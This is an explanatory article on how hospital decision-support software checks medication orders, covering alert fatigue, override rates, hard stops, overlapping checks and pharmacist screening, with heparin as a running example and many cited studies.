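# Hospital decision-support software and the oversight of patients' medication by nurses and doctors

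## How a drug order moves through a hospital and where software checks it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses patient data to give a clinician a warning, a recommendation or a risk score. In hospitals, much of it concerns medication. For example, one program compares a new drug order with the patient's allergies, and another computes a score that rises when a patient under treatment gets worse. Before this software existed, doctors, pharmacists and nurses checked by eye and from memory, and they still do much of the checking that way.

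In *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, Bates and colleagues (1995) studied 4,031 adult admissions at two Boston hospitals and estimated that drugs caused 6.5 injuries per 100 admissions. They judged 28% of the injuries preventable.

Heparin, an anticoagulant (a drug that keeps blood from clotting), is a good example to follow through the process. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot in the lung, and too much can cause a fatal bleed. The right dose depends on the patient's weight and on repeated blood tests.

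### From paper to order entry

Prescribers order drugs in a computer system called order entry, where most prescribing alerts appear. A doctor who wants heparin picks it from a list instead of writing it on a chart. American hospitals began introducing these systems in the 1990s, but about 38% still used handwritten drug orders in 2008. A 2009 federal law, the HITECH Act, tied government payments to the use of electronic records. By 2016, fewer than 3% of hospitals wrote orders by hand, according to a survey by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP).

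The early evidence was mixed. Bates and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, compared the same hospital units before and after they adopted computerized order entry. Serious errors that reached the patient fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days, but most of that drop was in errors that could have caused injury and didn't. Preventable injuries fell only from 4.69 to 3.88, a change that could easily be due to chance.

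In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) looked for errors that order entry itself encouraged. They surveyed 261 hospital doctors, mostly in training, observed doctors and nurses at work, and found 22 types of error risk. For instance, some users mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for dosing guidance. Carolyn Clancy, then head of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cautioned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that the study covered one hospital and one product. The study also counted risks rather than injured patients, so it cannot settle whether that system did more harm than good.

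### One heparin order, step by step

In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) give the best picture of which drug errors people caught without much software. They interviewed the staff involved in 334 errors at the two Boston hospitals in 1993. Each error had injured a patient or could have.

| Stage | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient | Main software at that stage now |
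|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) | Order entry with allergy, dose and interaction checks |
| Staff copy out and confirm the order | 40 | 13 (33%) | Order entry, which removes most copying |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) | Barcode checks and electronic cabinets |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) | Bedside scanners and infusion pumps with dose limits |

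Of the errors that were caught, nurses caught 86% and pharmacists 12%. The method may have somewhat overstated the nurses' share, since investigators visited the wards every day to ask for reports and would have heard less about orders that pharmacists had quietly corrected. Even so, nurses were clearly the main safeguard against doctors' mistakes, and almost nobody could catch mistakes that nurses made.

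At the ordering stage, the doctor decides whether the patient needs heparin and chooses the dose. In Boston, 60% of ordering errors occurred because the doctor did not know enough about the drug or the patient. Some doctors did not know, for example, that a common antibiotic combination interacts with warfarin, another anticoagulant. Order-entry software now offers standard doses and checks the order against the patient's record.

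When a check finds a problem, the doctor may see an interruptive alert, a message that the user must answer before continuing. A warning that the patient already receives another anticoagulant often takes this form. Overriding an alert means continuing despite it, which may be right or wrong for the patient. For example, a doctor switching a patient from heparin to warfarin is right to override the anticoagulant warning, because the two drugs have to overlap for some days. A hard stop is an alert that the user cannot override at that step, such as a block on any heparin order for a patient with no recorded weight.

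The checks don't catch every problem. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* reports how hospitals using one vendor's drug database scored on a standard test of order entry. In 2019 they averaged 85% on basic checks, which include allergies and drug interactions, and 56.6% on more advanced ones.

A pharmacist then verifies the order by checking it against the patient's kidney function, weight, allergies and other drugs. In 1993, pharmacists sometimes could not see the laboratory results that would have revealed a bad order, so the electronic record has given them more information to judge with. The prescriber still makes the final decision. *Quality improvement for parenteral nutrition in hospital* describes a hospital where a pharmacist who wants to change an order for intravenous feeding must find the prescriber or send a message, then wait for approval.

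Software can also approve orders in the pharmacist's place. This is called autoverification, and it lets through orders that meet preset conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* reports that 51.6% of US hospitals had this function in 2016. The figure was 73.4% in 2023, according to *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* (Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), though only about a fifth of the hospitals approached replied. These figures count hospitals that use autoverification at all, not the share of orders it handles. PSNet's *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (2020) describes a department where 32,000 of some 46,000 orders in a year bypassed the pharmacist this way. Despite how common autoverification is, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals,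 rules out its blanket use for selected drugs in its *Medication Dispensing* guidance for small rural hospitals. The guidance allows exceptions mainly for urgent cases or where a practitioner controls the whole process in person.

Shermock, Shermock and Schepel (2023) report in *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* that before Helsinki University Hospital introduced its new record system, some people there discussed letting decision support replace pharmacists' medication reviews. After the launch, prescribing errors increased and became more visible. The hospital was short of experienced nurses who could spot them, and doctors and nurses asked for pharmacist verification at weekends too.

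Checking software may influence which problems pharmacists address when they work alongside it. Santos, Okumura and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting patterns in clinical pharmacy interventions*, compared a Brazilian hospital before and after it added a rule-based checker. Afterward, pharmacists intervened in 13.4% of hospitalizations, up from 11.2%, and a larger share of their work involved duplicate treatments. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the checker caused these changes.

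**Dispensing.** Pharmacy staff choose the product, and in most US hospitals they stock it in an electronic cabinet on the ward. The Boston errors at this stage were often mix-ups between drugs with similar names or packaging, which a person catches only by reading the label closely. A barcode check is well suited to catching these mix-ups. Many cabinets also do not release a routine drug until a pharmacist has verified the order, except in emergencies.

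**Administration.** The nurse decides whether to give the drug now, to this patient. In barcode medication administration (BCMA), the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug to confirm that they match the order. This stops a nurse who has picked up insulin instead of heparin. A smart pump is an infusion pump that compares the programmed dose with limits stored in a drug library, and it can flag an entry of 9,000 units an hour where the nurse meant 900. Both devices check the stage at which people caught almost no errors in 1993. But as Shermock and colleagues point out, BCMA relies on correct orders, so if the heparin order is wrong, the scan will still match and the patient can get the wrong dose. Nurses still have to catch such errors, as they did with 55 of the 130 ordering errors in Boston.

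**Monitoring.** After some hours, a blood test shows how long the patient's blood takes to clot, and someone must raise or lower the dose. Leape and colleagues describe staff who left a heparin dose unchanged while the clotting time rose. Doctors often delegate routine changes to nurses under a written protocol, and in some US hospitals a calculator in the medication record now works out the new rate. The nurse no longer does the arithmetic but still has to judge whether the result makes sense for the patient. Other programs are meant to detect harm already under way. *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* (Murthi, Martini and colleagues, 2024) reviews one that issues real-time alerts about harm from oral anticoagulants and prompts a pharmacist to act.

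A deterioration score, computed repeatedly from the patient's record, estimates the risk of a serious decline. It may rise when a patient on heparin bleeds internally and the pulse quickens. The nurse can then escalate the concern, which means passing it to someone with more authority or skill, usually a doctor. If the patient collapses, the nurse can call the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards. Yun and van Zundert (2026), in *Beyond Human Error*, treat such scores as a second line of defense against a wrong dose that earlier checks missed. They add that the score helps only if a clinician responds well and in time.

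### Rules, scores and language models

Three quite different kinds of program do this work.

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down. For example, a heparin rule might warn whenever the platelet count drops below a set number. One Swiss system in the review by Murthi and colleagues looked for patients who received at least 5 grams of paracetamol a day for three days or more. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but it finds only what the person who wrote it thought of, and only if the record contains the data.

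To build a statistical risk score, developers fit a model to thousands of past patients' records. The model then turns a new patient's values into a probability, such as a 12% chance of a major bleed in the next two days. Someone has to decide at what probability the software should alert a nurse or doctor. Lowering that threshold catches more bleeds but causes more false alarms. The simplest scores are sums that a nurse can check by hand. In complex scores, it is hard to see which values drove the result, and Yun and van Zundert cite evidence that clinicians reject alerts when they cannot see the reasoning behind them.

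A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It can take in a nurse's free-text note about black stools overnight, connect it with the heparin order, and draft a suggestion to stop the infusion. Neither a platelet rule nor most scores would use that note. The model's advice can be fluent but wrong, and there is no list of conditions to inspect to find out why.

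Product labels are a poor guide to which kind a hospital has bought. Santos and colleagues describe their checker as "rule-based artificial intelligence."

### Ignoring the software and leaning on it

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If 100 heparin alerts include eight real dangers, the PPV is 8%. A low PPV contributes to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. For example, a doctor who has dismissed thirty irrelevant interaction warnings might close the next one, about a real bleeding risk, without reading it. Clinicians override most drug alerts, but an override alone doesn't prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) distinguishes these software alerts from bedside monitor alarms, which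 come from sensors on the patient and require different responses.

Alert fatigue means paying the system too little attention. Automation complacency and automation bias both mean relying on it too much.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system, or the task it covers, less closely than the system's reliability warrants. A nurse who stops comparing the heparin bag with the order because the scanner is nearly always right has become complacent. Automation bias is basing a decision on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when a doctor accepts a suggested heparin dose without looking at the kidney results. Experiments on over-reliance do not always separate the two.

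Both can produce the same two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a pharmacist approves a double order of anticoagulants that the duplicate check failed to flag. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice from the system, for example by raising the heparin rate because a calculator used another patient's blood result.

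The same doctor can have alert fatigue and rely too much on the software, dismissing the warnings that appear and taking the absence of a warning as proof that an order is safe. Showing fewer alerts should make each one easier to notice, but more orders will then pass without a warning, and people may wrongly treat that as proof of safety.

### When several checks amount to one

Hospitals check drug orders several times in sequence, expecting later checks to catch what earlier ones missed. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently.

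Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of errors get past all three, so ten out of 10,000 wrong orders reach a patient. Now suppose all three rely on the same faulty entry, so that the second and third miss every error the first misses. Then up to 10% of the wrong orders, or 1,000, reach a patient, as many as with one check alone.

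Real hospitals fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap greatly increases the share of errors missed. Suppose 1% of errors are undetectable by any of the three checks, and each check independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total miss rate to 10%. The combined miss rate is then about 1.07%, nearly all of it from the undetectable errors. That is more than ten times the rate if the checks were fully independent.

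A wrong weight in a patient's record can lead to a heparin overdose that several checks miss. Suppose a patient weighs 50 kilograms (110 pounds) and someone types 110 into the field for kilograms. At a common starting dose of 80 units per kilogram, the order entry software proposes 8,800 units instead of 4,000. The dose check accepts this because 8,800 units is normal for a patient of 110 kilograms, and a pharmacist who works from the same screen accepts it for the same reason. The barcode matches the order. A smart pump with limits per kilogram also allows the dose if its weight comes from the same record.

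Paper orders had the same weakness. At one of the hospitals that Leape and colleagues studied, staff were supposed to check for allergies at every stage, but the pharmacy knew only about allergies noted in the orders, and staff rarely copied them onto each order page. About a third of the orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic got past every check. If the three later checks had been independent, each would have had to miss roughly 70% of those orders for that many to get through.

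An independent check needs information that did not come from the faulty weight entry. The clotting test provides this because it measures the patient's blood, but its result arrives hours after the heparin is given. The nurse at the bedside can see before giving the drug that the patient is nowhere near 110 kilograms.

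## Warnings shown to the prescriber

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, slows the body's removal of warfarin, so a patient who takes both can bleed dangerously. Order-entry systems normally warn a doctor who tries to prescribe both. These systems also warn about many combinations that rarely hurt anyone.

### How an order sets off an alert

When a doctor picks an antibiotic from the list, the software attaches a code for its active ingredients and records the dose, route and frequency. Most automatic checks need that code, so they don't run if the doctor types the order as free text instead.

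The software then compares the order with the patient's record. It searches the allergy list for the drug or a related one, and the other active orders for interactions and duplicates. It also compares the drug and dose with limits for the patient's age and kidney function. The tables used for these checks usually come from a company that sells drug data, and some hospitals edit them.

An allergy warning can appear even when the drug ordered only loosely matches the one the patient is allergic to. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy check at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The check produces a warning if the patient is allergic to the drug ordered or to another drug in the same class, such as codeine and morphine. It also produces one when a doctor orders furosemide, which makes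 patients pass more urine, for someone allergic to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the drug database puts the two in one allergen group.

Each interaction in the tables has a severity grade. Experts agree about the most and least dangerous pairs of drugs, but there is no broad consensus on many of those in between (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). Commercial tables also differ in which pairs they list.

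The grade can determine how much the alert interrupts the doctor's work. Wright and colleagues describe the three alert levels in the record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built for itself. For warfarin with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, doctors saw a passive note at the top of the screen and did not have to respond. For warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, they got an interruptive alert and had to cancel one drug or give a reason for continuing. A hard stop prevented doctors from ordering phenelzine, an antidepressant, with the stimulant dextroamphetamine, because the combination can raise blood pressure dangerously.

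### Why most alerts are false alarms

The PPV of an alert depends on how common dangerous orders are (the prevalence), what share of them the software flags (its sensitivity) and what share of safe orders it leaves alone (its specificity):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 9 of the dangerous orders. It also flags 198 of the 990 safe ones (20%). Doctors therefore see 207 alerts, of which 9 are true, giving a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4.3%.

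If the specificity rises to 98%, the false alarms drop to about 20 and the PPV increases to about 31%. Better sensitivity would help much less. Software that caught all 10 dangerous orders but still had a specificity of 80% would produce 208 alerts, with a PPV of 4.8%. The PPV also falls when dangerous orders are rarer. If only one order in 1,000 is dangerous, even software with 98% specificity and 90% sensitivity has a PPV of 4.3%.

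A doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 198 of 207 alerts (96%) with the first version of the software and 69% with the more specific version. The difference would come entirely from the software, because the doctor would make no mistakes with either version.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park et al., 2022), clinicians checked 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul against the patients' records. Only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate, but 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate. The researchers had chosen types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the proportion of appropriate alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

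### What an override rate can and cannot show

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Its pooled estimate was that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. In the example of 207 alerts, two doctors could each override 165, or about 80%. One might accept all 9 true alerts and 33 false ones, which stops the dangerous orders that the software caught. The other might accept 42 false alerts and override all 9 true ones. Someone has to read the patients' charts to tell these doctors apart.

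Nanji and colleagues at the Brigham first studied 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient orders and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of the alerts. Their later study of hospital patients, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), covered nearly 340,000 overrides over three years in the hospital's home-grown system. The Brigham replaced its home-grown systems with a commercial one in 2015, so both sets of figures are historical. A third Brigham study examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. It used selected alerts, so its totals are not directly comparable with the others.

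| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate: outpatients, older system | Hospital patients, older system | Intensive care, commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types studied | 53% | About 60% | 81.6% |
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 89.1% for exact matches; 69.0% for potentially life-threatening reactions |
| Duplicate drug | Not given | 98% | Not studied |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | Most |
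| Age | Not given | 26.4% | 14.3% |

Doctors were nearly always right to dismiss allergy and duplicate warnings in the older system, but usually wrong to dismiss warnings about kidney function. AHRQ PSNet (2019) reports a separate study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings, in which reviewers judged over 96% of dismissals appropriate.

The kidney figures in intensive care changed completely because the commercial system gave different alerts from the older one. About half of its overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which doctors were often giving to correct a low blood level. The older system had no such alerts. A hospital that looked only at its rising override rate might have concluded that its doctors had become careless.

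Some overrides may harm patients. In the intensive care study, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or possible drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. But only 4 of the 56 events were definite injuries. Many of the others were changes on a heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. One patient with such a change had a cardiac arrest and later died, and the reviewers thought the override may have been the cause.

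None of the anticoagulant overrides in that study led to an injury. Often the doctor was stopping one anticoagulant while ordering another, and the software still counted the first as active.

The reasons doctors enter for overriding a warning are little help in judging whether the override was appropriate. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some of the available reasons were unrelated to interactions. Many let the doctor promise a future action, such as a blood test or a lower dose, which the doctor still had to order separately. Others let the doctor leave the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the reason. Doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

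### How much of the problem is alert fatigue

Doctors may override an alert because it is irrelevant, because they are tired of alerts in general, or because it comes at a bad moment. The Brigham's change of system helps to distinguish these causes.

The hospital had spent years trimming its own interaction tables. In May 2015 it moved to Epic's commercial record system and made few changes to the standard drug tables. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared three months in 2011 with the same months in 2015. Overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, although doctors placed fewer medication orders. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

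Wright, Aaron and colleagues studied the same change in the hospital's outpatient clinics. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Doctors accepted an alert by canceling one of the two drugs, which they did for 30.7% of alerts before the change and 6.2% afterward. They also accepted fewer alerts for drug pairs that had already triggered alerts before the change, which suggests that the overall drop was not simply due to the new alerts being less relevant. For ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, with warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%, and for a common antidepressant with a common stomach drug, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

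Alert fatigue could explain this, and in March 2016 the hospital tested the idea by hiding the least severe interaction alerts unless a doctor asked to see them. This halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderately severe alerts from 6.9% to 9.2%. The volume of alerts therefore mattered, but reducing it reversed only a small part of the earlier fall in acceptance. The recovery may have been limited because total medication alerts fell by only about a fifth, and because doctors who have stopped trusting a system may take longer than six months to trust it again.

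Wright and colleagues think the way alerts appeared was probably more important. In the old system, the alert came up as soon as the doctor selected a drug. In the new one, alerts for all the orders appeared together, when the doctor had filled in every detail and was about to sign. A single click dismissed them all, including the serious warnings. The severity levels differed only in color, icon and label.

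The time clinicians spend on alerts also suggests that they read few of them closely. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites one large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts of all kinds took about 71 hours of clinicians' time in a month, an average of less than five seconds each.

Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at the Brigham, from doctors in training to the committee members who approve alerts. The committees feared missing a danger more than false alarms, and some members said that colleagues did not trust clinicians to act without a prompt. Adding an alert was also easier than changing how a ward works. Once an alert was running, few people had the time or authority to retire it. About 430 people the researchers contacted never replied, so these views may not be typical, but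 they are consistent with the alert counts from the same hospital.

Clinicians and information systems staff also judged the success of alerts differently. Clinicians wanted alerts that told them something new about the patient, whereas one information systems staff member considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time.

### Removing false alarms

Masud and colleagues analyzed all 101,492 allergy alerts shown to prescribers at the Birmingham hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and more than half concerned opioids. Itching was the most common recorded reaction, and opioids often cause it without any allergy. Nausea, which is usually a side effect, was also common.

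In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. The researchers suggest that the hospital might safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, because these patients presumably tolerate the drug.

The lower figure is much easier to defend because it covers only patients who had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. The higher one adds patients whose only earlier doses came before that entry, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure needs a further check, because the researchers counted doses given, and neither they nor the software examined what happened to the patients afterward. A patient who received the drug and then had a rash would count as tolerating it.

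Suppressing an alert depends partly on somebody keeping the allergy list accurate. One clinician at the Brigham described patients whose records listed an allergy to a drug they had taken six times during their last stay. If nobody corrects the entry, each new prescriber has to work out that it is wrong.

A hospital can also test a new alert silently before showing it to anyone. Khan and Schnipper describe silent trials that ran for a few weeks and sometimes up to a month, in which the software recorded when the alert would have fired. Reviewers can then read a sample of the charts from those cases and estimate the alert's positive predictive value (PPV).

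### Turning an interruption into a note

Some alerts may work no better when they interrupt clinicians. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes an alert at the University of Iowa that fired when a patient had at least two drugs on hold for more than 48 hours. It was meant to make doctors decide whether to restart the drugs. Clinicians clicked on it 33,632 times in six months.

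The hospital then turned the warning into a passive note. Clicks fell to 305 in the next six months. Drugs held for more than 48 hours stayed on hold for a median of 85.6 hours, compared with 81.5 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff did not report more safety problems with held drugs.

The hospital saved its clinicians more than 33,000 clicks with no visible downside. But hardly anyone used the passive note either, so the comparison is between two ineffective alerts. Hospitals can't use it to predict the effect of softening a warning that doctors are acting on. Staff reports are also a weak test, because people often don't notice or report that a patient should have restarted a drug.

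Another option is to make the safer choice easier. Wong and colleagues describe how the Brigham's old system handled drugs that the kidneys clear. It lowered the default dose for patients with poor kidney function and notified the doctor of the change. The doctor could continue without responding. The commercial system instead displayed an alert that the order needed changing but proposed no new dose, so the doctor had to work it out. Lowering the default spares the doctor that calculation, but it also makes it easier to accept a wrong dose when the kidney result in the record is wrong.

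### Hard stops

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested a stricter alert for prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls it a "nearly hard stop". The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist raised the problem.

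The alert made clinicians much more likely to drop an order. Clinicians in the new group did so after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. An order counted as dropped if the clinician did not place it again within ten minutes.

The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the alert seemed so sure to work that withholding it from the comparison group looked unethical.

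At the comparison group's rate, clinicians in the new group would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more. The four delays amount to about one for every 21 of these extra stops. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the other stops prevented, which the trial did not measure. Some of the patients needed both drugs. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals still received the combination, sometimes for good reason.

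The Brigham made the opposite change when its new system replaced hard stops with alerts that doctors could override. Doctors then accepted only 21.6% of alerts about prescribing ciprofloxacin with the muscle relaxant tizanidine, a combination the old system had always blocked. Wong and colleagues looked for harm in intensive care and found no injuries among 43 overridden alerts for "contraindicated" combinations where the patient had received both drugs. This is only partly reassuring, because with so few cases the true injury rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the old system would have blocked only a minority of these combinations.

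A hard stop, which blocks the order, makes sense when the order is wrong for practically every patient or lacks information the doctor can supply at once, such as the patient's weight. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a harder case because the combination is dangerous but sometimes justified. If a hospital blocks such an order, it needs a quick way for the doctor to get an exception, and someone has to check that patients are not left without treatment. One alternative to blocking the order is to refer it to a pharmacist.

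### Whether patients come to less harm

Most research on alerts measures what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that 58 reported better prescribing. Only 11 measured what happened to patients, and 7 of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Among 44 studies of interaction alerts, O'Sullivan and colleagues found only 5 that measured patient outcomes.

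The count of favorable studies probably makes alerts look more effective than they are. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomized trials in the 2025 review, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Most of the weaker studies were before-and-after comparisons, in which an improvement that was already under way can be mistaken for an effect of the alert. Alerts that used laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, but interaction alerts did so in only 5 of 10.

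A more recent study of 178,097 hospitalizations in a Colorado health system, *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Trinkley, Simon and Rosenberg, 2025), shows that an alert can identify the right patients and still not protect them. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset, which can set off a fatal rhythm. The alert interrupted doctors who ordered one of ten such drugs for a patient whose earlier heart tracing had shown a very long QT interval.

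The odds of a drug-related QT problem were more than twice as high in patients for whom the alert fired, so the rule did identify people at risk. Doctors removed the order in response to about 60% of the alerts, a much higher rate than for most alerts. Yet QT problems were no less common after the health system introduced the alerts, and a doctor's response to the alert made no detectable difference. Mortality was higher afterward, but the data run from 2011 to 2024 and include the COVID-19 pandemic, so the increase is not evidence that the alerts caused deaths. The researchers argue that hospitals too often assume that doctors who know about a risk will find a way to reduce it.

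*The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* describes a better-controlled Australian study of interaction alerts. Researchers compared five hospitals before and after they introduced electronic records, and only some of the hospitals turned on the alerts. The hospitals without alerts show how much electronic records change prescribing in other ways. Melissa Baysari, who led the research, said in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that overall the alerts "had no impact". With only five hospitals, other differences between them could have hidden a modest benefit, but the result seriously challenges the assumption that turning on a standard set of interaction alerts protects patients.

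The most encouraging evidence comes from a Dutch trial in nine intensive care units, where doctors saw alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in that setting. The units switched to these alerts in random order, and the trial included 9,887 patients. High-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses given, a 12% reduction after adjustment for differences between the units and their patients. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care, and that staff monitored them better when a risky combination was unavoidable. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the result combines the effects of narrowing alerts in some units and introducing them in others.

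## Which clinician receives the alert

An alert that appears during ordering reaches someone who can change the order immediately, but many drug problems start later. Suppose a doctor correctly prescribes enoxaparin, a form of heparin that the kidneys clear, and the patient's kidneys begin to fail on the third day. When the new blood result arrives, nobody is at the ordering screen. The hospital must decide whether its software should alert the doctor, a pharmacist or the nurse who will give the next dose. That choice also determines who must judge the alert and who must follow up with the others if nobody acts.

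| Alert goes to | What this person knows | Power over the order | Added delay | Where the alert can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prescriber, during ordering | Why the patient needs the drug | Can change it | None | The doctor clicks past it |
| A pharmacist, who screens a list | The drug and the record, but often not the patient | Usually has to persuade the doctor | Hours, or a whole weekend | The pharmacist drops it by mistake, or the doctor never reads the note |
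| The nurse, before a dose | The patient's present condition | Can withhold a dose but not change the order | As long as it takes to reach a doctor | The nurse dismisses it, or the doctor does not call back |

### Straight to the prescriber

Alerting the prescribing doctor needs no handover, and it suits problems that already exist when the doctor places the order, such as two anticoagulants at once. It works less well for problems that develop later, such as kidney failure on day three. The software must then wait until a doctor next opens the patient's orders, or send a message that the doctor may not read for hours.

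Some hospitals show doctors certain alerts only on request. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The hospital's commercial software has 19 kinds of check. Four interrupt the doctor, three produce warnings only if someone presses a button, and the hospital switched the other 12 off. For 160 patients, the button would have brought up 1,799 alerts. The researchers did not record whether doctors ever pressed it, so the design may prevent alert fatigue only because doctors never see most of the warnings.

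### A pharmacist screens the list

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, doctors still see basic warnings as they order drugs. Once a day, a separate program applies 78 rules that combine drug orders with data such as laboratory results, and a pharmacist reviews the resulting alerts. The pharmacist follows a flowchart for each rule and either drops the alert or leaves a note in the patient's record. If the danger is serious, the pharmacist also telephones the doctor.

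Quintens, De Rijdt and colleagues (2019), in *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)*, counted 39,481 alerts over 18 months. Pharmacists left the doctor a note about 2,568 of them and both wrote and phoned about another 637, so about 8% reached a doctor. Of the remaining alerts, some were repeats that a pharmacist had already dealt with. Often, the doctor had already lowered the dose or stopped the drug, or the laboratory value had returned to normal.

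Geneva University Hospitals built a smaller program, PharmaCheck, with 20 rules for its general internal medicine wards. Skalafouris, Reny and colleagues (2022), in *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck*, tested it over 132 days in 2020, during which it produced 447 alerts. Pharmacists raised 90 of them with a doctor, who changed the treatment or added monitoring in 63 cases.

The Geneva researchers used PPV in an unusual sense, to mean the share of messages that led to such a change. With the pharmacist between the software and the doctors, it was 63 of 90, or 70% (the paper gives 71%). If all 447 alerts had gone to doctors and they had made the same 63 changes, it would have been 14%.

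The gap between 70% and 14% shows how many irrelevant alerts the pharmacists removed, but not that they made treatment safer, because the 14% figure is based on the assumption that doctors would have found the same 63 problems without help. Doctors would probably have missed some of them, given how many alerts they override.

Better evidence on this point comes from Leuven, where about half the alerts on the pharmacists' list were warnings of very severe interactions that a doctor had already overridden. Pharmacists raised only 1,198 of these 18,902 overrides (6%) with a doctor and let the rest stand. In a sample of 84 telephone calls about them, doctors changed the treatment or increased monitoring in 81 cases. The calls concerned the most dangerous combinations, and some doctors might have acted anyway. Still, these orders had gone ahead despite the original warning, and talking to a pharmacist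 apparently changed what most of the doctors did.

Lille University Medical Center in France sorts its alerts by urgency. On weekdays, one pharmacist is on call for critical alerts from 1,348 beds and passes real problems to the pharmacist who knows the ward, and that pharmacist contacts the doctor. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 594 of 1,554 critical alerts over 22 months led to a recommendation, and that doctors accepted 423 of those recommendations.

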